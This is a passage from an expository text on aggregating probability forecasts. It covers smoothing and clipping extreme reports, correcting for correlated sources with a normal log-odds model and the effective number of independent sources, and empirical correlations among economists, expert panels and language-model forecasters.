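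As a result, the limit on evidence for a rare event is much higher than the limit on evidence against it. With a prior of 1% and e = 5%, a source that reports 100% supplies evidence of about 1,900 to 1 for the event, while one that reports 0% supplies only about 20 to 1 against it. Even so, allowing for the possibility that the source failed makes little difference to a forecast of 0%, because that forecast is only one percentage point below the prior.

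### Likelihoods estimated from counts

A decision maker who estimates likelihoods by counting past cases will also get zeros. Suppose that in the earlier spam filter example, the word "meeting" appears in none of 50 spam emails and in 10 of 50 non-spam emails. The estimated likelihood under spam is zero, so the filter will never classify an email containing "meeting" as spam, whatever other words it contains.

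Additive smoothing, which people also call Laplace smoothing when the added number is one, adds a small number a to every count. If something has V possible values and one of them occurred c times in N cases, the estimate is

(c + a) / (N + aV)

Here V is 2, because the word is either present or absent. With a = 1, the likelihoods become 1/52 for spam and 11/52 for other mail, so "meeting" is 11-to-1 evidence against spam. Each estimate is the mean of the Beta curve that results from a flat prior on the unknown rate, so the added ones are the pseudo-counts from the previous section. Kahn's experiments used a correction of this kind to estimate the prior from past cases.

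The formula is flat smoothing with a share that depends on the amount of data. Rearranging it gives

(1−e) × c/N + e/V, where e = aV / (N + aV)

With 50 emails, e is 3.8%, and with 5,000 it is 0.04%. If "meeting" appears in none of 5,000 spam emails and 1,000 of 5,000 others, seeing the word is 1,001-to-1 evidence against spam. A zero count therefore gets more weight when it comes from more emails, which a fixed e does not allow for.

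Additive smoothing therefore corrects only for small samples. It does not correct for mislabelled emails, and collecting more of them would make the decision maker more confident in the wrong likelihoods. The failure interpretation gives a reason to keep a minimum share even when the counts are very large.

Counting can also help with a source that reports probabilities directly. If a forecaster gave 0% to 200 outcomes and three of them happened, their 0% should count as about 1.5%. On questions with four outcomes and a flat prior, this corresponds to an e of 6%. But counting needs a very long record to distinguish a source whose 0% outcomes happen once in 1,000 times from one whose 0% outcomes happen once in 10,000.

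### Clipping and powers

Many published experiments instead clip the forecasts, which moves any probability beyond a limit back to that limit and leaves the rest unchanged. Allard and colleagues suggest keeping probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999 to avoid deadlocks. Kahn set a minimum of 10⁻⁴ for each expert's probability and 10⁻⁸ for the combined forecast, because a zero would make the log score infinite. With a prior of 50%, two experts at 10⁻⁴ bring the combined forecast to about 10⁻⁸, so further experts who agree with them have no effect on it.

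*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a forecasting system in which a language model searches the web and updates a written summary of its beliefs. The system clips submitted forecasts to between 2% and 98%, and forecasts from runs that reach their time limit to between 5% and 95%. Starting from 50%, one run can therefore supply a likelihood ratio of at most 49 to 1, or 19 to 1 if it reaches the time limit. The narrower range makes sense if an interrupted run is more likely to be wrong.

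In a comparison version without the summary, runs that failed to submit a forecast counted as 50%, which amounts to smoothing with e = 100% toward a flat forecast. Such a forecast has no effect on a product when the prior is 50%, but when the prior is 10%, dividing it out would turn a failed run into 9-to-1 evidence for the event. With one language model, the comparison version submitted only 6.2% of the time on prediction-market questions, against 82.4% for the version with the summary. Murphy left those results out because they reflected both the quality of the forecasts and the ability to recover from failures.

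Raising a forecast to a power below one also makes it less extreme, and a later section uses powers to correct for correlation. But a power leaves zeros at zero. The table shows what each method does to the odds from a single report on a yes/no question with a prior of 50%:

| Report | Unchanged | Smoothed, e = 5% | Clipped to 2%–98% | Raised to the power ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
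| 80% | 4 to 1 | 3.7 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 28 to 1 | 49 to 1 | 9.9 to 1 |
| 99.99% | 9,999 to 1 | 38.8 to 1 | 49 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| 100% | Infinite | 39 to 1 | 49 to 1 | Infinite |

Smoothing and clipping mostly affect extreme reports, while the power ½ halves the log odds of every report. The power therefore lowers 80% to about 67%, but a report of zero is still a veto. Clipping is the only one of the three that treats 99% and 99.99% the same. A decision maker who wants both smoothing and a power should smooth first, because a power applied first leaves zeros at zero, and smoothing then raises them to e/K as if the power had not been applied.

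Smoothing does the most harm when a source's high confidence is justified. If a source is calibrated at 99%, smoothing by 5% cuts the odds it contributes by almost three-quarters. That may be a reasonable tradeoff for protection against a source with no track record, but it is a poor one for a source whose 99% forecasts have come true 99% of the time.

Smoothing also makes it possible to combine forecasts that completely contradict each other. Suppose one source gives an event 100% and another gives it 0%. If the decision maker smooths both by the same share, the reports cancel and the combined forecast is 50%. Smoothing the first by 1% and the second by 5% gives odds of 199 to 39, or a probability of 84%. The combined forecast then depends only on the shares, which express how much the decision maker trusts each source.

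### Copies of the same forecast

Smoothing each source separately does not correct for correlation. Suppose ten sources have read the same news story and all report 80%, starting from a prior of 50%. The right answer is still 80%, or 4 to 1, but the product rule gives about a million to 1. Smoothing by 5% turns each 80% into 78.5%, and the product is still about 400,000 to 1. To bring the product down to 4 to 1, the decision maker would have to smooth each report by 88%, and that percentage would be wrong for any other number of sources repeating the same story.

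The separate mixtures assume that each source fails independently. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) works out what happens when one failure affects every source. In its example, witnesses try to identify a suspect in a police line-up, and the prior probability of guilt is 50%. In a fair line-up, a witness identifies a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. But there is a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, for instance because the suspect stands out, and each witness then picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not.

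On these figures, three identifications out of three give a 94% probability of guilt, the highest that unanimous witnesses can reach. Ten out of ten give only 59%. In a fair line-up, each witness misses a guilty suspect almost half the time, so ten identifications in a row would be surprising and suggest that the line-up was biased. Gunn and colleagues connect this with an ancient Jewish rule that freed a defendant if all the judges condemned him to death.

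If the same 1% chance of bias applied to each witness separately, ten identifications would give odds of about 500,000 to 1 in favor of guilt. When the bias is shared, the odds are 1.4 to 1.

A decision maker who worries about a shared failure can smooth the combined forecast once, instead of smoothing each report. For the ten readers of the news story, a mixture of 95% product and 5% prior gives 97.5%, or 39 to 1, and adding more readers cannot push it higher. This is much closer to the correct 4 to 1 than the 400,000 to 1 from smoothing each report, but it is still far too confident, because the story can be wrong even when there is no shared failure.

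## What do correlated sources do to the result?

The simplest correlated source is an exact copy. Suppose A and B start from a prior of 50%, have independent evidence, and report 80% and 30%. Multiplying their odds, 4 to 1 and 3 to 7, gives 63%. A third source that only repeats A's forecast adds no evidence, so the right answer is still 63%. But multiplying the odds from all three reports gives 87%, and a second copy raises the result to 96%.

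A decision maker who notices that one report copies another can delete the copy. Partial overlap is harder to correct for, because the decision maker has to work out how much of each further report to count, which requires a model of how the reports vary together.

### The normal model of log odds

French in 1981 and Lindley in 1982 proposed models in which the sources' log odds follow normal distributions. Kahn rewrote these models in terms of the sources' calibration, accuracy and correlation. A source's movement, x, is its reported log odds minus the prior log odds. The mean of x is m if the event happens and −m if it doesn't, and its variance is s² in both cases. Given the outcome, the movements of any two sources have correlation r. If r is positive, then when one source's evidence is misleading, the other's tends to be misleading too.

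With a single source, the height of each bell curve at x gives the likelihood of the report. The logarithm of the ratio between the two heights is

[(x + m)² − (x − m)²] / 2s² = 2mx / s²

A calibrated source already reports this quantity as x, so 2m/s² must equal 1. This means the variance of the source's movements is twice their mean, a fact that *Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) also uses. If m is 1 and the prior is 50%, the source typically reports 73% when the event happens, and it moves in the wrong direction about 24% of the time.

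Now take n equally good, calibrated sources and add up their movements to get S. If the event happens, S has mean nm. Its variance is the sum of n variances of s² and n(n−1) covariances of rs², which comes to ns²[1 + (n−1)r]. Putting this mean and variance into the formula for a single source gives

2 × nm × S / (ns²[1 + (n−1)r]) = S / (1 + (n−1)r)

The combined forecast is therefore

L* = L₀ + (x₁ + … + xₙ) / (1 + (n−1)r)

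Looking only at the sum loses no information about the outcome, because the differences between the sources' movements are independent of the sum and follow the same distribution whether or not the event happens.

When r = 0, the divisor is 1 and the formula is the product rule. When r = 1, the divisor is n and the formula averages the log odds, as the geometric pool does. For r between 0 and 1, the formula multiplies the average movement by n/(1 + (n−1)r). This is a form of extremizing that moves the forecast away from the prior instead of away from 50%.

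Five sources that all report 80% from a prior of 50% give these results:

| Correlation r | Divisor | Combined odds | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 141 to 1 | 99.3% |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 47 to 1 | 97.9% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 1 | 5 | 4 to 1 | 80% |

The formula can work tolerably even when the reports are far from normally distributed. In the earlier example, where the expert has read the same news story as the decision maker half the time, r is 0.5 and each report is either 80% or 20%. Two reports of 80% should combine to give 86%, which is what the formula gives.

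### The effective number of sources

Kahn measures the accuracy of a forecast by how far, on average, it moves toward the truth in log odds. One calibrated source moves m, and k independent sources together move km. For n correlated sources, the figure is m × n/(1 + (n−1)r). So they are worth as much as this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n−1)r)

| Sources | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
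|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| No limit | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

When r is positive, the effective number of independent sources never exceeds 1/r. Adding sources cancels out their separate mistakes but not their shared ones. If r is 0.5, a hundred reports of 80% justify a forecast of 94%, the same as two independent reports of 80% would.

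Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found the same kind of limit for sources that estimate a quantity, and called the upper bounds "remarkably low". They also found that the value of each further source can drop quickly, and that even unlimited sources can be worth much less than perfect information. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, looked for an intuitive explanation of Clemen and Winkler's formula, which implies that another correlated expert usually adds very little. Jacobs's later analysis gives an exact effective number of independent sources in some cases and only lower and upper bounds in others.

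### What it costs to assume independence

Kahn simulated ten calibrated experts forecasting yes/no events with a prior of 50%, using 500 events for each of the correlations 0, 0.2 and 0.5. Kahn ran 30 trials for each group size. In each trial, Kahn picked experts at random, estimated the weights on half of the events and scored the forecasts on the other half.

When the correlation r was 0, the product rule scored as well as the normal model. Its log score got steeply worse as r and the number of experts rose. Averages of the probabilities did much worse than the normal model at low correlations but matched it when r was 0.5.

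The normal model shows why. The table gives the expected log score for ten experts with m = 1, the average movement of Kahn's experts:

| Correlation r | Product rule | Geometric pool | Sum divided by 1 + 9r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

A single expert would score 0.49, and always forecasting 50% would score 0.69. At a correlation of 0.5, multiplying ten good forecasts is therefore worse than always forecasting 50%. At a correlation of 0.2, the product rule has already lost nearly all of its advantage over the geometric pool.

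Correlated sources make the product rule's mistakes too confident. At r = 0.5, the corrected formula divides the product rule's log odds by 5.5. This doesn't change their sign, so both methods favor the wrong outcome on the same 17% of events. On those events, the product rule's log odds for the wrong outcome average 5.6, a probability of about 99.6%. The corrected formula reduces that to about 73%.

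Kahn also used two medical data sets, one on diabetes and one on liver disorders, and turned each measurement into a forecast. The normal model did not always perform best on this data, but Kahn concluded that it seems to outperform the product rule when the dependence is high.

### Why one correlation is not enough

The normal model assumes that a single number describes how the sources are related. Suppose instead that five sources each give 80% or 20%, are right 80% of the time, and have a correlation of 0.5 in every pair. The right answer after five reports of 80% still depends on how the correlation came about:

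| Source of the correlation | Right forecast |
|---|---|
| Half the time all five read one news story; otherwise each has a separate hint | 85% |
| Normal model | 91% |
| Each source separately has a 71% chance of reading a common story, and otherwise has a hint of its own | 92% |

In the first row, the chance that all five sources read the same story rises from 50% to 75% when they all agree, because five readers of one story always agree, while five separate hints all agree only about a third of the time. In the last row, on average one or two of the five sources have separate evidence, and their agreement with the rest counts for more.

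Correlations between pairs therefore do not determine the answer for larger groups. As with Morris's joint calibration function, a full description of the dependence requires a number for every combination of reports. *Learning of Optimal Forecast Aggregation in Partial Evidence Environments* (2018) proposes a simpler model, in which each expert sees some of a fixed set of conditionally independent pieces of evidence. Two weather forecasters who use the same measuring equipment fit this model.

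In such a model, a weighted product is sometimes exactly right. Suppose that three independent clues, A, B and C, each favor an event 4 to 1, and that the prior is 50%. One source knows A and B, another knows B and C, and a third knows only B:

| Source | Clues | Report | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A, B | 94% | 1 |
| Second | B, C | 94% | 1 |
| Third | B | 80% | −1 |

The three clues together give 64 to 1, or 98.5%. Multiplying all three reports gives 1,024 to 1, because it counts clue B three times. Multiplying the first two reports and dividing by the third gives 16 × 16 / 4 = 64 to 1. This is a weighted product with weights of 1, 1 and −1. It works however strong the clues are, because for each clue, the weights of the sources who know it add up to one. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* gives this as a general condition for a weighted product to be optimal.

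Without the third source, no weights can count A, B and C once each. Counting A once requires a weight of 1 on the first source, and counting C once requires a weight of 1 on the second, but together these weights count B twice. The two reports of 94% do not show how much of each came from B.

Srinivasan and colleagues calculate how much a group would gain if its members explained their forecasts, so that everyone could see which evidence was shared. Suppose that ten sources have read the same report, that each also has private evidence, and that the report is as informative as each source's private evidence, which makes r 0.5. All ten forecast 80%. If the report is 4-to-1 evidence and the private evidence is neutral, the right answer is 80%. If the report is neutral and each source has private evidence of 4 to 1, the combined odds are more than a million to 1. The formula gives 93% in both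 cases because the forecasts are the same.

If the sources explain their forecasts, the decision maker can count the shared report once and all the private evidence in full. The ten sources are then worth 5.5 independent ones instead of 1.8, and each additional source adds another half. This is the most favorable case. Srinivasan and colleagues also consider overlaps in which each new source adds less than the last. There, explanations raise the value of the ten sources only from 1.8 independent ones to 2.0, and the limit of 1/r remains.

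### Estimates of a quantity and negative weights

Correlation has similar effects when sources estimate a number, such as next year's inflation rate. Winkler's 1981 model, in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, allows the sources' errors to be correlated and gives manageable formulas if the errors are normal. With a flat prior, the best combination of two estimates is a weighted average that gives the first source the weight

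w₁ = (s₂² − r s₁s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2r s₁s₂)

and gives the second source 1 − w₁. Here s₁² and s₂² are the variances of their errors.

Suppose that the variances are 1 and 4 and that the estimates are 10 and 14. The table shows what the correlation does:

| Correlation r | Weight on the first estimate | Weight on the second | Combined estimate | Variance of its error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 10.8 | 0.80 |
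| 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 10.4 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1.08 | −0.08 | 9.7 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 1.57 | −0.57 | 7.7 | 0.54 |

At r = 0.6, the best estimate is 9.7, which is lower than both reports. On these figures, when the first source is 1 too high, the second is 1.2 too high on average. The second source tends to exaggerate the first one's errors, so its report of 14 suggests that the first source's 10 is already a little too high.

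The second source becomes more useful again at very high correlations, because the decision maker can then infer much of the shared error from the gap between the two estimates. But the decision maker has to be sure of the correlation. If r were 0.9, the estimates would typically differ by only about 1.2, so a gap of 4 suggests that the assumed variances or correlation are wrong. Winkler notes how sensitive the combined distribution is to the degree of dependence.

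Statisticians have disagreed about negative weights. According to Clemen's 1989 review, *Combining forecasts*, Bates and Granger argued in 1969 that they are anomalous, and Dickinson offered an explanation of them in 1975. Ruling out negative weights keeps the combined estimate within the range of the reports. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* shows that rules with this restriction are inefficient in practice, as they were for calibrated experts' probabilities.

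#### Overlapping samples

Two sources that merely share some of their data do not produce negative weights. In *Combining Overlapping Information*, Zeckhauser (1971) considers two investigators who sample the same normal distribution, with a known variance of 1, and report only their averages. One has 30 observations with an average of 3.93, and the other has 40 with an average of 4.25. They know that they share 10 observations, but not which ones.

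The best estimate of the true mean weights each investigator's average by the number of observations that only that investigator has. Here those numbers are 20 and 30, and the estimate is 4.122. If one sample lies entirely inside the other, the smaller sample's average gets zero weight. In the table above, this happens at r = 0.5, so shared data alone can't produce a correlation of 0.6. A correlation that high could arise if the second source gives the shared data too much influence.

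The combined estimate is as precise as one from 54.5 observations. The investigators have 60 different observations between them, but lose the equivalent of 5.5 because nobody can tell which ones they share. Zeckhauser compares them to examiners who must agree on a doctoral candidate's grade. Each examiner understood some answers that the others couldn't judge, and working out which ones they had all understood would be hard and embarrassing.

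Clemen's 1987 paper with the same title, *Combining Overlapping Information*, studies experts whose opinions are dependent because they share information. It covers both yes/no and normal data, and reports some surprising effects of the dependence. Suppose two people each see 10 coin flips, 9 of which are the same, and each reports the number of heads. A decision maker who knows about the overlap can work out the total number of heads if the reports differ, but not if they match. If one person reports 7 heads and the other 6, the flip that only the first person saw was heads and the flip that only the second saw was tails, so there were 7 heads in 11 flips. If both report 7 heads, their separate flips were either both heads or both tails, and the total is either 8 or 7.

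#### Choosing sources

For a simple average of n estimates with equal variances s² and equal pairwise correlations r, the error variance is s²(1 + (n−1)r)/n, so the effective number of sources is the same as for probabilities. If each estimate has a typical error of 10 and r is 0.5, the average of ten has a typical error of 7.4, and adding more sources cannot bring it below about 7.1. If the ten sources were independent, the average would have a typical error of 3.2.

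Real sources are unlikely to be equally correlated, but an equally correlated panel can still represent them when their forecasts are combined by simple averaging. *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025), a study of professional economic forecasters, proves that the accuracy of simple averages at each group size depends only on the average size of the errors and their average dependence.

The two features pull in different directions when a decision maker is choosing whom to ask. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* compares types of forecasters who differ in accuracy and in how much their errors vary together. In small groups, the most accurate type should be in the majority, while in large groups the type whose members are least alike should dominate. For example, suppose one type has an error variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and the other has a variance of 2 and a correlation of 0.1:

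| Forecasters averaged | Accurate but alike | Less accurate but varied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.22 |

The figures are the error variances of the averages, and the less accurate forecasters are the better choice from the fifth one on.

### When the product is too timid

The product rule moved the forecast too little for the earlier pair of sources that were wrong together only 2% of the time, because their errors were negatively correlated. If r is negative, the divisor 1 + (n−1)r is less than one, so the forecast should move further from the prior than under the product rule. Two reports of 80% with a correlation of −0.5 justify odds of 256 to 1, or 99.6%, whereas the product rule gives 94%.

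Negative correlation arises when sources fail under opposite conditions. Suppose one rain sensor is always right on dry days but only 60% of the time on damp days, and another is the reverse. If half the days are damp and rain is equally likely on both kinds of day, each sensor is right 80% of the time. At least one of them is right every day, so whenever they agree, both are right. Their correlation is −0.25, for which the normal formula gives 97.6%, closer to 100% than the product rule's result but still too low.

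The correlations in a large group of sources can't all be strongly negative. The variance of the sum can't be negative, so r can't fall below −1/(n−1), which is about −0.11 for ten sources. But small negative correlations still have a large effect. With r = −0.05, ten sources are worth about 18 independent ones.

The product rule can also give a forecast that is not extreme enough when the correlation is positive, if one source is much weaker than the other. Suppose a strong source has m = 1, a weak one has m = 0.25, both are calibrated and r is 0.8. The normal model then gives their movements weights of 1.67 and −1.67. If the strong source reports 80% and the weak one reports 40%, the right forecast is 95%, but the product rule gives 73%. The weak source mostly picks up the same misleading influences as the strong one. Its low report suggests that those influences pushed toward "no", and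 that the strong source reached 80% despite them.

### Two reports, three answers

Even with only two experts, both calibrated, the decision maker needs to know how their evidence is related. Weatherson (2021), in *Mixing Expert Opinion*, illustrates this with three games. In each game, Carmen has 25 white and 25 black marbles and secretly marks one at random. Two experts, Ivy and Zack, each inspect a jar that contains the marked marble and report the share of white marbles in it as their probability that the marked marble is white. Someone who heard only one expert should adopt that expert's forecast.

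In the first game, Carmen fills a jar with the marked marble and nine others drawn at random, and shows it to Ivy. She then returns the nine to the supply, draws nine again at random, and shows the new jar to Zack. Ivy's and Zack's evidence is conditionally independent, so the product rule is exact.

In the second game, Carmen replaces only some of the nine marbles before Zack looks, and the decision maker knows how many. In the third game, one expert sees a jar of 20 marbles and rounds the answer to the nearest 10%. Carmen removes ten unmarked marbles and shows the remaining ten to the other expert, who knows more because fewer marbles could be the marked one. The decision maker doesn't know which expert saw which jar.

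The table shows the right forecast for two pairs of reports:

| Relation between the experts' evidence | Reports of 70% and 80% | Reports of 40% and 80% |
|---|---|---|
| All nine other marbles replaced | 90% | 73% |
| Five of the nine replaced | 84% | 67% |
| One expert better informed, but unclear which | 79% | 80% |

No formula that uses only the two reports can produce all three rows. For reports of 40% and 80%, the third row gives the highest forecast, so it isn't a weakened version of the first. If an expert had found 4 white marbles among the last ten, the jar of 20 would have held at least 6 black ones, and the other expert couldn't have reported more than 70%. The 80% must therefore have come from the better-informed expert, and the decision maker should adopt it.

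Weatherson finds that adopting the report furthest from the prior is usually about right in the third game, since a stronger opinion generally reflects more evidence. For the second game, Weatherson suggests mixing the geometric pool and the product rule in proportion to how much of the evidence is separate. With five of nine marbles replaced, this gives 84% and 68%, close to the exact answers.

Weatherson also considers a decision maker who is unsure how much the evidence overlaps. The reports then give information about the overlap as well as the marble. Replacing one marble changes the share of white ones by at most ten percentage points, so reports of 40% and 80% show that Carmen replaced at least four.

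## How correlated are real forecasters?

The effective number of sources depends on their correlation, so using the formula requires a realistic figure for it. Clemen and Winkler's 1999 review reported that empirical studies generally find high correlation between experts. Published figures range from about 0.1 to above 0.9, partly because groups of forecasters really differ and partly because researchers chose different quantities to correlate.

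### Economists and expert panels

Some of the highest correlations come from economics. *Combining Economic Forecasts* (Clemen and Winkler, 1986) compared four econometric models, which are systems of equations fitted to past economic data. Three private firms and the US Bureau of Economic Analysis ran the models, which predicted growth in US national output (GNP), with and without adjusting for inflation, one to four quarters ahead. The forecasts covered 1971 to 1982, and each model made 45 or 46 of each kind. The error is the forecast minus the actual growth rate.

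The 48 correlations between errors, which cover six pairs of models, two growth rates and four horizons, all lie between 0.82 and 0.96 and average 0.90. The models overshot and undershot in the same quarters. This was not just a shared constant bias, since none of their average errors differed significantly from zero. The correlations average 0.86 for forecasts one quarter ahead and 0.92 for longer ones, perhaps because more events that no model can predict happen over a longer period.

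Participants in the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters tend to overestimate or underestimate growth together. *Combining Forecasts under Structural Breaks Using Graphical LASSO* (2022) attributes this to their use of the same public information.

A second large body of data comes from expert elicitation, in which researchers ask specialists for probability distributions over unknown quantities. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) describes a database at Delft University of Technology that holds 45 such studies with over 7,000 distributions, on subjects including nuclear power, volcanoes, dams and banking. The experts also answer calibration questions whose true values the researchers know or later learn.

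*Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) analyzed 40 expert panels, each with at least ten experts and ten calibration questions. Cooke recorded where the true value fell in each expert's distribution, for example at the 30th percentile, and correlated these positions between experts. Correlating the forecasts themselves would be useless, because every expert gives a large number for the volume of an eruption and a small one for the weekly growth of a lava dome. The correlation between experts averaged 0.39, so when the true value was surprisingly high for one expert, it tended to be surprisingly high for the others. The experts were much less alike in whether their 90% ranges contained the true value.

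*An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts* (Wilson, 2017) examined every study in the Delft database and found that correlation between experts was more common than correlation between one expert's own answers. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports that 93% of the studies Wilson tested had correlations between experts of 0.67 or higher. If that figure describes typical pairs, it is hard to reconcile with Cooke's average of 0.39. It may instead count every study with at least one such pair, which is a much easier condition to meet because a panel of ten has 45 pairs.

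Measured correlations also vary by chance. Cooke's panels answered 14 calibration questions on average, and with so few questions the measured correlation between two unrelated experts would typically differ from zero by almost 0.3. The 2020 comparison had only three experts. One pair was positively correlated, another was strongly negatively correlated, and the third showed no correlation. A decision maker can therefore learn more from the average over many panels than from the correlations within one.

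### Language models

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 yes/no questions from Metaculus to three language models from different companies: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. For each question, each model received the background text and returned one probability. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the result, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, and the other two pairs had correlations of 0.75 and 0.74, for an average of 0.77. For comparison, Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for members of human crowds, from Mannes and colleagues (2014).

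The questions resolved between 2019 and 2025, so the models might have read some of the answers during training. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists this as one of two ways that answers leak into tests of forecasting, along with giving the forecaster information from after the forecast date. Spiro flagged a question as probably leaked if all three models gave the right answer a probability above 95%. This removed 154 questions, and the average correlation on the remaining 414 was 0.78.

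The check is rough. It misses questions whose answers only one or two models had seen, and it discards questions that were merely easy. Because it removes only successes, it also makes the models look worse than they were. Their Brier scores rose from 0.16–0.18 to 0.21–0.25, and always forecasting 50% would score 0.25.

Testing models on questions that opened after their training data ended avoids the problem. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, using 113 yes/no questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters in the second quarter of 2025. They compared Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a smaller open model that they had trained further on forecasting questions. They measured the average gap between two models' probabilities, not the correlation between their errors. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave forecasts close to Gemini's,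 while those from Grok 4 and the smaller model were further away.

They then tried all 101 ways of drawing five forecasts from these models with at most three from any one, and averaged each set. The best set had two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model by itself, but excluding it and choosing the best remaining set lowered the score by 1.7 points, on a scale where always forecasting 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Excluding either Gemini or GPT-5 lowered the score by less than 0.1, since each could replace the other.

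These differences are small, and Aitchison and colleagues chose the best set on the same 113 questions they used to score it. They consider the ranking more reliable than the sizes of the differences. They also did the web research in advance and put it in fixed prompts, so some of the clustering may come from models reading the same evidence.

The errors of repeated forecasts from one model are even more correlated. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 with web search lowered the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.142 (6.6%). By the earlier formula for the error of an average, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.93 between the runs' errors.

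Studies of other tasks give figures in between. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models gave rough estimates of quantities, and the errors of different models correlated at 0.59. Averaging each model's errors on each question first raised the correlation to 0.83, but a few questions with extremely large or small answers inflated that figure. Measures that limit the influence of such questions gave 0.64 to 0.67.

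In the same study, repeated runs of the model looked independent because, on a given question, their deviations from the model's average answer were almost uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. But if that average is ten times too high, every run shares the error. Counting each run as a new source would be justified only if the runs' errors relative to the truth were independent.

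*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine language models on classifying 1,000 items, which is judging rather than forecasting. The average correlation between two models' mistakes was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their mistakes were independent.

### Why errors go together

In *Why are experts correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu (2009) model judges who base their opinions on cues, such as a patient's symptoms. The correlation between two judges depends on five factors: how many cues there are, how correlated the cues are, whether the judges use different cues, how they weight them, and how consistently they apply them. The correlation between the cues is a central factor.

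In a hypothetical example, two doctors each average four test results, with no tests in common. If any two tests correlate at 0.5 among patients with the same diagnosis, the doctors' averages correlate at 0.8. With ten tests each, the correlation is 0.91. Averaging cancels what is peculiar to each test and leaves what the tests have in common, so the doctors' opinions become more correlated as they use more tests. Random lapses reduce the correlation. If they double the variance of each doctor's opinion, the correlation in the four-test case falls from 0.8 to 0.4.

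Experts on the same panel usually share more than their data. Cooke points out that they have similar training, follow the same literature and often know each other. Conversation makes their forecasts more alike, and Spiro cites experiments in which people who saw each other's predictions gave less diverse ones and were sometimes less accurate as a group.

*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) asked several language models separately for stock-trading signals, and the models agreed. Spiro suggests three causes for this agreement: the models learn from much of the same internet text, their developers refine them with similar kinds of human feedback, and they have similar architectures. Spiro did not test these explanations against each other.

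Better models may also make more similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. More accurate models agreed more often, as did models with shared characteristics. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public information links the two models. Among the 15 small models, however, those from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than others.

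If many people consult the same few models, human errors could become more correlated too. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved toward the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20, but their movement toward the eventual result explained this. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so the question remains open.

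### From correlations to independent sources

The effective-number formula, n/(1 + (n−1)r), turns these correlations into rough equivalents:

| Sources | Correlation | Effective number | Limit with unlimited sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four econometric models | 0.90 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Ten experts from Cooke's panels | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Ten members of a human crowd | 0.2 | 3.6 | 5 |
| Three language models on Metaculus questions | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
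| Ten runs of GPT-5.1 with web search | 0.93 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Thirty estimates from different small language models | 0.59 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Nine language models classifying items | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

Averaging the forecasts of three language models is little better than using one model's forecast, roughly as the table implies. The table may be misleading for someone who multiplies the forecasts, because the r in the normal model of log odds is not the correlation that Spiro measured.

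### Correlated errors from separate evidence

The normal model uses the correlation between sources' movements in log odds, given the outcome. Spiro instead calculated the correlation between sources' errors across all questions, pooling those that resolved "yes" with those that resolved "no". Even sources with completely separate evidence have correlated errors on this measure.

With a prior of 50%, the two sources whose separate hints are right 80% of the time have forecast errors with a correlation of 0.64, but the correlation that matters for multiplying, between their hints given the outcome, is zero. If the event happens, a source's error is −0.2 when its hint is right and −0.8 when it is wrong, an average of −0.32. If the event does not happen, the average error is +0.32. Every forecast short of certainty is too low for an event that happens and too high for one that doesn't, so both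 sources tend to err in the same direction. The covariance of their errors is 0.32², or 0.102, and the variance is 0.16, which gives the correlation of 0.64.

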